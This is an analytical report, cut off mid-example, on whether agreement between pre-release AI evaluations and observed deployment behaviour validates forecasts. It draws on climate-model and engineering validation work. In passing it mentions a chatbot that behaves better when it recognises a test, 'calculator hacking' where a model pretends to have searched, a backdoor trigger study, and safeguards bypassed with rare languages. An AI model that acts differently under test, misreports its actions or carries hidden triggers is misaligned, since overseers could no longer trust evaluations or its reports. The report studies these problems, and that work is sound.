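# Does agreement between evaluation results and observed behaviour validate predictions about AI deployment?

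## What is a prediction about deployment, and what would it mean to validate one?

Developers test AI systems before release. In this report, an AI system is whatever a company tests and then releases to users, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Developers test partly to find faults and partly to forecast how often the system will cause harm, or how much it will help, once large numbers of people use it. After release, they can measure what the system does and compare that with the forecast. A good match tempts everyone involved to trust the next forecast too. When they should do so is a question of validation, which engineers and other users of computer simulations had worked on well before today's chatbots existed.

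In an invented example, a developer tests its new chatbot on 100,000 requests, and a grader finds 10 harmful replies. The developer releases the chatbot, samples 100,000 replies from real conversations, and again finds about 10 harmful ones. Next, it plans to let the chatbot read and send users' email, and must decide beforehand whether the harm this would cause is tolerable. It runs the test on the version with email access and finds 12 harmful replies per 100,000. The developer is inclined to trust this result because the first test closely matched what it found after release.

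Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made numerical forecasts like these in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.4 answer requests from older conversations, used its answers to forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and then checked the forecasts against real ChatGPT traffic.

### The vocabulary

An evaluation is a test of an AI system for a particular ability or tendency. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, the governance researcher Alan Chan gives as examples the ability to offer useful instructions for building weapons and a tendency to show gender bias when rating job applications. Some people use the word only for tests of the system and its outputs, while others include studies of a system already in use and of its effects on people, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes in *Under the radar* (2024).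 The narrow sense applies here because the question is how a test before release relates to what happens after it.

An observable is a quantity that someone can measure and compare with a prediction. In the invented case, it is the number of harmful replies per 100,000 in the sampled conversations. A deployment quantity is a number about the released system that a decision depends on but that nobody can measure when the decision has to be made. In this case, it is the rate of harm once the chatbot has access to email. Engineers call a deployment quantity the "quantity of interest". As Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, nobody would need to predict this quantity if they could measure it in time.

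Turning test results into a number about the world requires a predictive model. In climate science, the model may be an enormous computer program. For a chatbot, it is often just the unstated assumption, which can be wrong, that the rate in deployment will be the same as the rate in the test.

Agreement is closeness between the predicted and observed values of an observable, given the uncertainty of both. The developer's counts match exactly, at 10 harmful replies in 100,000 in both the test and deployment, but they are small enough that the true rates could still differ considerably. If harmful replies occur independently of one another, the counts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate in deployment anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.7 times the true rate in the test.

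A prediction, taken together with its stated uncertainty, is valid if it is accurate enough for the decision it serves. Agreement between two numbers the developer already has does not by itself establish this, because validity concerns a number the developer does not have yet. Oliver and colleagues state that consistency with observations, by itself, only assures you that the predictive model can reproduce the observed quantities under the conditions of the observations.

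### Verification, calibration and validation

People who say they have "validated" a forecast may have done any of several things. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a report on simulations in science and engineering by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, distinguishes three of them.

Verification means checking that the calculations were done correctly. For a simulation, that means finding out how accurately the computer code solves the equations it is meant to solve. For a chatbot developer, the checks are simpler, such as whether the script counted each reply once, whether the grader saw the whole reply, and whether anyone divided by the wrong total. A forecast can pass all these checks and still rest on a badly wrong assumption.

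Calibration, or fitting, means using data to set the parameters of a predictive model. The committee's running example is a ball dropped from a tower. The equations contain the strength of gravity and a coefficient for air friction, and the analyst adjusts both until the calculated drop times fit the measured ones. A developer does the same if it notices that past systems misbehaved half as often in use as in tests, and so halves every new test result. (For a comparison forecast, Williams and colleagues fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, from results on deliberately difficult prompts to the real rates of earlier GPT-5 releases, and used it to predict the rates for GPT-5.4.) A fitted model tends to match the data it was fitted to, so that match is poor evidence of anything further. AI researchers also often use "calibration" to mean how close forecast rates are to realised rates, but "rate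 accuracy" is a less ambiguous name for that.

Validation means determining how well a predictive model represents the real world for its intended use, so the accuracy required depends on that use. If an engineer needs to predict a ball's drop time to within two seconds, rough guesses at gravity and friction may be enough. To predict it to within a tenth of a second, she has to calibrate the model and perhaps treat air resistance more accurately. Likewise, a developer deciding how many human reviewers to hire can probably use a forecast that is off by a factor of two, but a developer that has promised a regulator to stay below 12 harmful replies per 100,000 needs a more accurate forecast.

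### Why a predictive model is not valid in general

By this definition, validity is a property of an individual prediction. The same model can give one good answer and one bad answer about the same object. In the committee's example from structural engineering, the estimate of the maximum stress in a component may be far more uncertain than the estimate of the average stress, so no single statement of error covers both.

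Newtonian mechanics is the standard example of a false theory that can make valid predictions. Scientists hold that a theory is false if any observation contradicts it, and by that standard Newton's theory is false. Engineers still use it every day, and Oliver and colleagues explain that engineers' predictions can be valid provided the theory's faults don't significantly affect the quantity they are predicting. Newton's theory can predict roughly where a navigation satellite will be tomorrow, but it can't predict that the satellite's clock will gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, because it leaves out the relativistic effects that cause the gain.

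*Model Validation and Prediction*, the fifth chapter of the committee's National Academies Press report, says that the generic term "validated model" does not make sense. It calls instead for stating the quantity, the accuracy, and the domain of applicability, meaning the range of conditions in which the predictions and their uncertainties are reliable. For the chatbot, "we have validated our test" would become something like "for English-language chat without tools, between March and June, our test predicts harmful replies per 100,000 to within a factor of three". The second statement is less impressive, but it makes clear that the validation does not cover email.

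This standard may seem too strict, since every interesting decision concerns conditions that nobody has tried. The committee points out that refusing to use a predictive model until someone has proved it accurate can lead to inaction when action is needed, and gives tsunami evacuations and climate as examples. It also objects to treating the best available model as a stand-in for reality. A developer or regulator may well have to act on a poorly supported number, but it matters that they know the support is poor, because then they can add a margin, release to fewer people, or watch more closely.

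### Four steps beyond the observations

For AI systems, the support is often poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report attributes this gap to benchmarks (standardised tests) that don't measure what they claim to, to the weak link between benchmark scores and behaviour with real users, and to the fact that no one can foresee every way a system might fail.

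"Does not reliably predict" leaves room for some predictions to hold up, and which ones do depends a good deal on how far they reach beyond what anyone has observed. A little notation helps. Sort the requests that a chatbot receives into kinds of situation *s*. Let *p(s)* be the share of requests of that kind and *h(s)* the probability that the chatbot replies harmfully to one of them. The overall rate is then

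$$r = \sum_s p(s)\,h(s).$$

The developer in the invented case has observed *r*, but not *p* or *h*, the two quantities inside the sum. A further prediction can go wrong because *p* or *h* changes, or because *r* was the wrong quantity to measure in the first place.

**To a later sample of the same use.** Suppose the developer only wants next month's rate, for the same chatbot and the same sort of users. This is the nearest thing to simple repetition, and here a track record can do nearly all the work. The National Academies Press chapter has a weather example from Norman, Oklahoma: 90% of daily high temperatures fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's next-day forecast, against 14°F for the rule "tomorrow will be like today". Anyone can read off those errors without knowing how the forecast works, because the event repeats every day and the comparisons pile up. The chatbot developer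 has one comparison. It also needs some reason to think that *p* and *h* are holding still, and they may not be. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one GPT-5 release than it changed from one release to the next. (OpenAI was also updating system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives, during that time, so one can't put all of the drift down to users.)

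**To new conditions.** Now suppose the chatbot stays the same but *p* changes. At first, 95% of requests are in English and produce 5 harmful replies per 100,000, while 5% are in a language that was rare in the training data and produce 105 per 100,000. The overall rate is 10 per 100,000. If the product becomes popular abroad and the second share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 25. A difference between languages is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past a system's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data.

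This step is risky because new conditions don't always look new. In the ball-drop example, the analyst has timed a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres, and wants to predict the drop time of a softball from 100 metres. The height is outside the range of the data. The softball seems to be inside it, because its size and density lie between those of the other balls, but its surface may differ in smoothness, which the equations leave out. The committee adds that when a problem has very many parameters, virtually any new case lies outside the region that the data enclose. This matters for AI deployment because conversations surely vary in more ways than balls do. The National Research Council also acknowledges in its glossary that in practice it may be hard to tell whether a case lies outside that region.

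Chan proposes a partial check in which a team sees the results of some evaluations and predicts the results of others that it has not been allowed to run. If the team fails, it probably cannot predict behaviour in real use either. I think success in any such exercise is weaker evidence, because it only shows that the team can predict one test from another, and real use differs more from the tests than they differ from each other.

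**To a new AI system.** When the developer replaces the chatbot with its successor, *h* changes, possibly in situations where it used to be zero. GPT-5.1 brought a habit that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the system uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. No amount of watching earlier releases would have yielded a rate for this. Someone had to run the new system, and on suitable requests. (Simulated deployment, the replaying of old conversations, would have turned it up before release.)

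The change can be smaller than a new release. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that test results do not predict what will happen if someone modifies a foundation model, the general-purpose system on which developers build a product. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to revise a forecast.

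**To a different quantity.** The warm chatbots also show what can happen when the thing measured is not the thing that matters. In the invented case, the developer counts harmful replies, but what it presumably cares about is harm to people. If *c(s)* is the average damage that a harmful reply does in situation *s*, the expected damage per request is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,h(s)\,c(s),$$

and knowing *r*, however precisely, does not fix this sum. Ten rude remarks and ten wrong drug doses give the same rate. To get from one to the other the developer needs evidence of another sort, about who receives the replies and what they do with them.

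Connecting the chatbot to email involves several of these steps at once. People will ask for new things, the developer will probably have to alter the system to use the new tool, and sending a message to the wrong person is an action with consequences that a bad chat reply does not have. The earlier match supports the forecast of 12 only to the extent that things stay the same. It may support it even less than that, because two errors could have cancelled out. A test twice as provocative as real use, run on a chatbot that behaves twice as well when it recognises a test, would also have produced 10 and 10.

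## Why can a predictive model match the observations and still predict wrongly?

Two chatbots can produce the same rate of harm for different reasons. Chatbots A and B each give 10 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. A receives 100 dangerous requests in those conversations and fails on 10% of them. B receives 1,000 and fails on 1%. Now suppose that one determined user of each chatbot makes a dangerous request ten times, and that the attempts are independent, so that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

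$$1-(1-0.10)^{10}\approx 65\%\ \text{for A},\qquad 1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx 9.6\%\ \text{for B}.$$

A developer who knows only the overall rate can't tell which of these chatbots it has. If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous and *h* is the probability of failing on one, the developer has measured only the product *ph*, and every pair of values that multiplies to one in ten thousand fits equally well. Sampling a million more conversations would make the estimate of *ph* more precise but wouldn't reveal *p* or *h*. The developer could find both by counting the dangerous requests, which gives *p*, and then dividing the overall rate by *p* to get *h*.

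Real attempts are rarely independent. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same words, repeating a prompt ten times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. A user who learns from each refusal, however, may do better with every try. Either effect would change the 65% and the 9.6%, but the new figures still couldn't be worked out from the overall rate.

If usage doesn't change, the developer can predict next month's harmful replies without knowing which chatbot it has, because both will produce about 10 per 100,000 conversations. But if a news story draws 900 extra dangerous requests per 100,000 conversations to each chatbot, the count will rise to 100 for A and only 19 for B.

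### Errors that cancel

Now suppose that A's developer wrongly believes its chatbot is like B. It thinks dangerous requests are ten times as common as they are, and that the chatbot fails on them a tenth as often as it does. Its forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match the observations month after month, because the two errors cancel when the rates are multiplied, but it will put the determined user's chances at 9.6% when they are 65%. Compensating errors like these could also go unnoticed in an overall rate of the kind that Williams and colleagues forecast for ChatGPT.

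Climate scientists argued over a much larger case in the 2000s. *Modeling the Effects of Aerosols on Climate*, a chapter by Rind, Chin and colleagues in a US government report, recounts that more than 20 simulations reproduced the past century's warming once they included human influences, even though inputs such as climate sensitivity and radiative forcing were very uncertain. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Radiative forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²), caused by greenhouse gases, pollution and other influences. With greenhouse gases alone, the models would have warmed about 40% too much on average. Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, cool the planet overall and brought the simulated warming down to the observed level, but nobody knew how strong that cooling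 was.

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total human forcing differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, mostly because their aerosol forcings differed by a factor of three, and that the models with higher sensitivity had lower total forcing. Rind and colleagues add that models whose sensitivities differed by almost a factor of three could all produce the observed trend.

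A simple energy balance explains how. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, writes it as

$$Q = F - \frac{T}{S},$$

where *F* is the total forcing, *T* the warming so far, *S* the eventual warming per W/m² of forcing, and *Q* the heat still flowing into the oceans. He takes *Q* as 0.7 W/m² and *T* as 0.7°C. If *F* is 1.8 W/m², *S* has to be about 0.64, which comes to roughly 2.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide if a doubling adds 4 W/m². If *F* is 1.4, the answer is 4°C, and if *F* is 2.2, it is 1.9°C. All three combinations reproduce the same 0.7°C of past warming. As with the chatbots, there is one observation and more than one unknown.

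Knutti examined a newer set of models, CMIP3, and found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing. Sensitivities were around 3.2°C, with a standard deviation of 0.7°C, and forcings were around 1.8 W/m², with a standard deviation of 0.5 W/m². He thought the pattern was unlikely to be chance. Modellers know how much the Earth has warmed, and they plausibly chose forcing data and approximations partly because the results matched that warming.

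He replied to those who found this alarming that the correlation matters little for long-term projections. He ran a simpler climate model many times with sensitivities between 1 and 7°C, and selected one group of runs in which sensitivity and forcing were uncorrelated and another with the correlation of −0.5. The correlation narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by only about 20% and left the average almost unchanged. In a third group, with a correlation of −0.8, the spread shrank by more than half in the twentieth century and the early twenty-first, but the effect was small by 2100. By then greenhouse gases dominate, so a model with high sensitivity warms a lot whatever its aerosols did in the past. The range of projections for 2100 therefore already included most of the disagreement about sensitivity.

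That reply deals with errors that differ from model to model. Knutti also discusses errors that all the models share, which are more troublesome. Only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the first of two ways in which aerosols change clouds, and only 5 included the second. If the missing effects amounted to another −0.5 W/m², the models' average sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2°C, to about 5.2°C, to stay consistent with past warming, and long-term warming would then be much larger. He thought the total aerosol effect was probably fairly small, but accepted that if it wasn't, the models' agreement with past warming would be partly spurious.

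Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues (2012), in *Reply to "Comments on 'Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?'"*, objected that using the fit to show that aerosol forcing must be small is circular if modellers have any latitude to choose aerosol forcings that fit the warming record. They added that the cancellation need not last, because aerosols fall out of the air in about a week while the main greenhouse gases stay there for decades to centuries. Cleaner air would therefore remove the cooling and leave the warming. Knutti himself claimed that projections for the next few decades are insensitive to aerosol forcing only if the ratio of sulphate to greenhouse forcing stays similar, and a rapid clean-up of the air would change that ratio. Knutti is more convincing about the spread of projections for 2100, at least in a high-emissions scenario, while Schwartz and colleagues are more convincing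 about what the match alone can establish.

In CMIP5, the next generation of models, differences in climate sensitivity fell far short of fully offsetting differences in aerosol forcing. *Why does aerosol forcing control historical global-mean surface temperature change* covers 14 of these models, with aerosol forcings from −0.35 to −1.60 W/m², and attributes about 85% of the variance in their simulated warming to the differences in forcing. If sensitivity had fully offset the aerosol forcing, the simulated warming would hardly have depended on it.

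The generation after that, CMIP6, simulated too little warming between 1960 and 2000 and then caught up. *Suppressed Late-20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models Explained by Forcing and Feedbacks* (Smith and Forster, 2021) traces this partly to higher sensitivity, which first amplified the cooling from aerosols and later the warming from greenhouse gases. On average the models were about right for the present day, so checking only the end point would have missed the earlier error.

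Morgenstern (2024), in *Using historical temperature to constrain the climate sensitivity*, looked at 16 CMIP6 models with sensitivities between 2.5 and 5.6°C and found that the more sensitive ones still tended to have stronger aerosol cooling. In one British model, greenhouse gases warm the planet by about 2°C and aerosols cool it by about 0.9°C. To fit the observed record best, he had to cut the greenhouse warming by 30% and the aerosol cooling by around 75%.

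A second observable, the difference in warming between the hemispheres, has helped. Most human-made aerosols are in the Northern Hemisphere, so a model with strong aerosol cooling should warm the two hemispheres differently. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* reports that the observed difference in the mid to late twentieth century fits the less sensitive models better. Because the two errors don't cancel in this difference, it serves the same purpose as a count of dangerous requests would for the chatbots.

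### Equations of the wrong form

When errors cancel, some combination of parameter values may still be right. But if the equation itself has the wrong form, no values are right everywhere, and fitting the equation to data can hide this.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this with an imaginary machine so simple that all the true answers are available. Someone puts in an effort *x* and gets out an amount of work *y*. The analyst believes that *y* = β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency. In reality friction takes a growing share, and the work is

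$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope of this curve at the origin, where there are hardly any losses. The analyst doesn't know about the friction, takes noisy measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, and fits a straight line through the origin.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives an estimate for β of 0.562 from 11 measurements, with a standard error of 0.029, which puts it three standard errors from the true value. With 91 measurements the estimate is 0.571 and the standard error is 0.012, so it is more than six standard errors away. With unlimited data the estimate settles at 0.565 and the standard error falls to zero, so the analyst would be completely certain of a wrong value. (*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives almost the same limit, 0.5658, for efforts from 0.2 to 4.) More data can only identify the best-fitting straight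 line, and the slope of that line isn't the machine's true efficiency.

Within the fitted range the line is quite serviceable. O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature at all, so the analyst would probably report good agreement. The trouble comes further out, as one can work out from the two equations:

| Effort | Actual work | Work predicted by the fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
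| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −4% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | +13% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 | +30% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | +74% |

At high effort, the analyst's predictions would be worse with the true efficiency than with the fitted one. A line with slope 0.65 predicts 3.9 units of work at an effort of 6, which is 30% too high, while the fitted line's prediction is 13% too high. The fitted value of β partly accounted for friction, which improved predictions near the data. Statisticians use the term "discrepancy" for the error that no choice of β can remove.

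In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The analyst's equation also rises and then falls, but it describes the cooling incorrectly. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 readings from the early part of the heating, all taken before the peak it was used to predict. The fitted equation predicted a maximum temperature of 19.4 (standard error about 1.6) at time 5.0. The true maximum was 12.2, at time 2.2.

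A developer who predicts the rate in deployment by halving the test rate is using the first machine's equation, with the test rate in place of effort and one half in place of β. The true relation may be curved, perhaps because the worst test results come from contrived requests that real users seldom make. In that case, the rule can work on a run of similar releases, so that a good deal of data supports the factor of one half, and still fail on an unusually bad release.

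*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) explains that a misspecified model may give incompatible parameter values when fitted to different parts of the data, so such differences are a practical warning sign. For the simple machine, even with unlimited data, the fitted slope is 0.605 for efforts up to 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. A developer could fit its correction factor separately to mild and severe misbehaviour, or to older and newer releases, and check whether it changes.

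Analysts can also add an explicit error term to the fitted equation. This corrects predictions inside the range of the data, but outside that range the correction is only as good as the analyst's prior knowledge of the error. The term works best when placed where the error arises. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) illustrates the use of an error term in a toy problem whose true parameter value was 0. An ordinary least-squares fit moved the parameter to 0.25 to compensate for an error in the equation, while an analysis that included an error term gave estimates concentrated near 0. The paper notes that one of the example's assumptions may be optimistic.

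### Does a match count if the model was tuned to it?

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether data used to fit a model can also count as evidence for it. For example, a developer might adjust its forecasting rule until it reproduces last year's harm rate, then cite that rate as evidence for the rule.

Many scientists would say that data can't support a theory they were used to construct. The philosopher John Worrall has defended a version of this view, and he calls data that weren't used in this way "use-novel". One of his examples is the idea that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. A defender of that idea can accommodate any fossil by saying that God created it with the rock, so no fossil supports the idea. Worrall allows that data can fix the details of a theory for someone who already accepts its core, but he holds that data used this way can't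 also support the core.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, replied from a Bayesian point of view that there is nothing improper about using data twice. In Bayesian statistics, data favour one hypothesis over another to the extent that it made them more probable. For a model *M* with an adjustable parameter *k*, that probability is an average over the values that *k* might have had:

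$$P(D\mid M)=\sum_k P(k\mid M)\,P(D\mid k,M).$$

The order in which the analyst looked at the data and chose *k* appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a chatbot produced 10 harmful replies per 100,000 in its test, and two rules predict its rate in deployment. Under the rigid rule, the deployment rate equals the test rate. Under the flexible rule, it equals *k* times the test rate, where *k* is 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, all equally plausible beforehand. Ignoring sampling error, an observed deployment rate of 10 had a probability of 1 under the rigid rule and 1/10 under the flexible rule, which predicts 10 only if *k* = 1. Both rules can fit this result perfectly, but it favours the rigid one by ten to one. If the observed rate is 5 instead, the rigid rule is refuted, and the flexible rule gains support from the same observation that was used to set *k* to 0.5.

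Data used to tune a rule can therefore support it, but the more flexible the rule, the weaker the support. This also explains much of what Worrall wanted. A theory that could fit any fossil record spreads its probability so thinly over the possible records that the actual one gives it almost no support.

Knutti made a similar defence of the climate models. He proposed treating the observed warming of the twentieth century as a constraint that rules out some combinations of parameters, and no longer treating the simulated warming as an independent check. The parameters in the remaining combinations would then naturally be correlated, and the right way to predict is to run all of those combinations forward and report the spread. He also listed obstacles to interpreting the existing models this way: they don't sample the full range of uncertainty, the starting probabilities are unclear, and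 the argument assumes that structural error in simulating global temperature is small.

Those obstacles are the strongest reason to use fresh data. The Bayesian sum requires a record of every value of *k* that the analyst would have been willing to adopt, and people rarely keep one. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of its grading instructions and reports the one that best reproduces the observed harm rate. If each version had a 10% chance of coming close by luck, the chance that at least one would is 88%. A reader who sees only the winning version cannot apply the discount. If the developer instead chooses a version before comparing it with new data, the reader doesn't need to know how many versions the developer tried.

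A rule with one adjustable factor can always match a single past release, so that match is no evidence for the rule's form. If the same factor fits ten releases, nine of those comparisons could have failed, so their success is evidence even though the developer used all ten to fit the rule. Steele and Werndl are right on this point, but they compare rules with one another, and the better of two rules may still be too inaccurate for the decision at hand.

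### Many systems with the same test score

In machine learning, the AI system itself is uncertain as well as the predictive model, because the training process only partly determines which system results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different systems that do equally well on held-out data, meaning unseen examples from the same source as the training data.

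They introduced the idea with an epidemic, and a similar calculation illustrates it. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and a fraction γ of the infected recover each day. Early case counts grow at the rate β − γ. An epidemic with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 and another with β = 0.25 and γ = 0.05 both double about every three and a half days, so they are hard to tell apart from early counts. But at its peak, the first has about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second about 48%. Choosing whichever pair fits the early counts slightly better is therefore an almost random choice between very different forecasts.

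D'Amour and colleagues then trained real systems several times, changing little more than the random numbers used in training. Their image classifiers scored almost identically on ordinary test photographs but differed more on distorted ones. Their systems for detecting eye disease diverged on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) report an extreme case. They trained 100 copies of a language system called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with the subject and object swapped (if the doctor visited the lawyer, did the lawyer visit the doctor?), their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

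These systems were small and narrow by the standards of 2026, and later work is more encouraging in some respects. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers and found that, for a wide range of changes in conditions, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy under the new conditions quite closely. The relation was weaker for some kinds of change, including one set of tissue images from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) then showed that on some real data, systems with better test scores do worse under new conditions, and that earlier studies could have missed this because of the systems they chose. Test scores often carry over to new conditions, but a developer needs evidence about its own change of conditions before assuming that they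 will.

Among language models, the warm chatbots are a newer example, since their benchmark scores gave little sign of their extra errors. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker one. The researchers trained a chatbot to write insecure computer code only when a request contained a trigger. The chatbot then also gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, but only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested it without the trigger would have seen little wrong. Because the researchers planted the trigger deliberately, the experiment shows that such a gap can exist but does not show how often one arises by accident.

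This especially weakens inferences from one release to the next. Training the largest systems is so expensive that developers presumably don't train 100 copies to see how much they vary, so they see only one outcome. A good match between the first chatbot's test results and its observed behaviour is evidence about that chatbot and about the test as applied to it. A successor with the same test score could still behave differently in situations that the test didn't cover and the training didn't determine.

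### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establish that the model is true, not just check its calculations. Natural systems are open, which means that a model of them always depends on inputs that people know incompletely. A groundwater model, for instance, needs the properties of rock that nobody has drilled into. If its output matches the measurements, the model may be right, or its errors may offset one another, and more than one model can produce the same output. Concluding that the model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it rained). They accepted that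 observations can confirm a model, but only partially and by degrees.

A deployed chatbot is surely an open system too, since its behaviour depends on what its users type, the software around it and changes the developer makes after release. But the point about logic applies to every empirical claim, so it can't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. Nobody has verified, in this sense, the model behind the temperature forecasts for Norman, Oklahoma, but the measured accuracy of its past forecasts is still an excellent reason to consult it before planning a day outdoors.

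Oreskes and colleagues' point that several models can fit the same observations is stronger, because how much it matters varies from case to case and can often be determined. The two epidemics match on next week's cases but differ at the peak, just as chatbots A and B have the same rate next month but respond differently to the determined user. If all the explanations that fit the data give nearly the same answer for the deployment quantity, a developer can rely on that answer without knowing which explanation is true. If their answers differ, the developer needs an observation that the explanations predict differently, which another month of the same counts won't provide. Oreskes and colleagues also held that confirmation grows with the diversity of the observations as well as their number.

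A developer can compare only the explanations that someone has thought of, however.

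## When can a match support a prediction of something not yet observed?

Engineers often have to predict something nobody has measured, such as the load at which a new wing will break. Oliver and colleagues concluded that, besides agreement with existing data, an engineer needs a theory she can trust in both the old and new conditions, and must keep the less trustworthy parts of her calculation within their tested range.

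### A doubtful part inside a reliable theory

For example, a weight on a spring may be slowed by a fluid-filled damper, like the shock absorber in a car. Newton's second law relates the weight's acceleration to the forces on it, and nobody doubts the law for an everyday weight. But the law doesn't specify those forces, so the analyst has to add formulas for the spring's pull and the damper's drag, and those formulas may be wrong.

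Oliver and colleagues call this combination a composite model. They write the reliable theory as

$$\mathcal{R}(u,\tau;r)=0,$$

where *u* is the state of the system (here, how the weight moves over time), *r* is the scenario (how heavy the weight is and where it starts, so *r* is not a rate of harm here), and τ is whatever the theory needs but doesn't supply (the forces). The analyst replaces τ with an approximation τ<sub>m</sub>, the embedded model, which has parameters θ to fit and its own scenario variables *s*.

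The observable *y* and the wanted quantity *q* both follow from the same state:

$$y=\mathcal{Y}(u,\tau;r),\qquad q=\mathcal{Q}(u,\tau;r).$$

If *y* is the weight's position at certain times and *q* is its highest velocity, the weight's motion determines both. Measurements of *y* can therefore provide information about *q*.

Extrapolation is possible because *r* and *s* differ. For a building, *r* includes its shape and the loads on it, and a new building may be unlike any before it. But the formula for the stress inside a steel beam depends only on *s*, the local conditions, such as the temperature and how far the steel has stretched. If the new building stretches its steel no further than laboratory tests did, the engineer is using the formula inside its domain of applicability. *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities* (Moser, Terejanu and colleagues, 2012), an earlier report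 by the same four researchers, describes this as extrapolating in *r* while interpolating in *s*. The engineer can check that every beam stays within the tested range by running the whole calculation for the new building. She has to know which local conditions matter, though, and for some embedded models that is still a research problem.

### Where to put the error

Embedded models are imperfect, so the analyst needs some way to represent their error. A common method comes from Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), who illustrated it with a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. They fitted the parameters together with a statistical correction for the discrepancy. In the notation above, that gives

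$$y=\mathcal{Y}(u,\tau_m;r)+\delta_y(r).$$

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that the correction δ<sub>y</sub> works within the range of the data. But it corrects positions, and the maximum velocity, *q*, would need its own correction, δ<sub>q</sub>. The analyst has no measurements of *q* to fit δ<sub>q</sub> to, and she couldn't test a guess. Knowing that a predicted position was 0.05 too high doesn't tell her how wrong her prediction of a heavier weight's maximum velocity will be.

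Chatbot A receives 100 dangerous requests per 100,000 conversations and fails on 10% of them. Suppose its developer counts the requests correctly but believes the chatbot fails on only 5%. The developer predicts 5 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations and observes 10. Adding 5 to the predicted count will make next month's forecast right. But the developer will still estimate that a determined user has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, because that estimate still uses the 5% failure probability. If the developer instead corrects the failure probability to 10%, the forecast will also be right, and the estimate for the determined user will rise to 65%.

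Oliver and colleagues make the same move in general. They put an error term ε<sub>m</sub> inside the embedded model, so that it runs through the whole calculation:

$$\mathcal{R}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon_m;r)=0,\quad y=\mathcal{Y}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon_m;r),\quad q=\mathcal{Q}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon_m;r).$$

Whatever the analyst learns about ε<sub>m</sub> from *y* now changes her prediction of *q*. This helps only if she has put the term where the error is. If the chatbot's developer had been right about the 5% failure probability but had missed half of the dangerous requests, correcting that probability would have made an accurate estimate wrong. Analysts of physical systems can place the term more easily, because if they trust the theory, the error has to be in the embedded model.

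The analyst then takes three steps. In calibration, she fits the parameters of the embedded model and its error term, along with their uncertainties. In validation, she checks whether each observation is a plausible outcome of the fitted model. She includes the data used for fitting, because even the best fit may be poor. In predictive assessment, she asks whether those checks were demanding enough for *q*. This means asking whether *q* depends on something they did not test, and whether the prediction takes any embedded model outside its domain of applicability. She also asks whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the decision.

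### The damper that warmed up

Oliver and colleagues tried this out on a simulated weight, spring and damper. They knew how the system really behaved, but the imagined analyst did not. The weight starts at rest, 4 units from its equilibrium. The analyst assumes that the spring's pull is proportional to displacement and the damper's drag to velocity, so that

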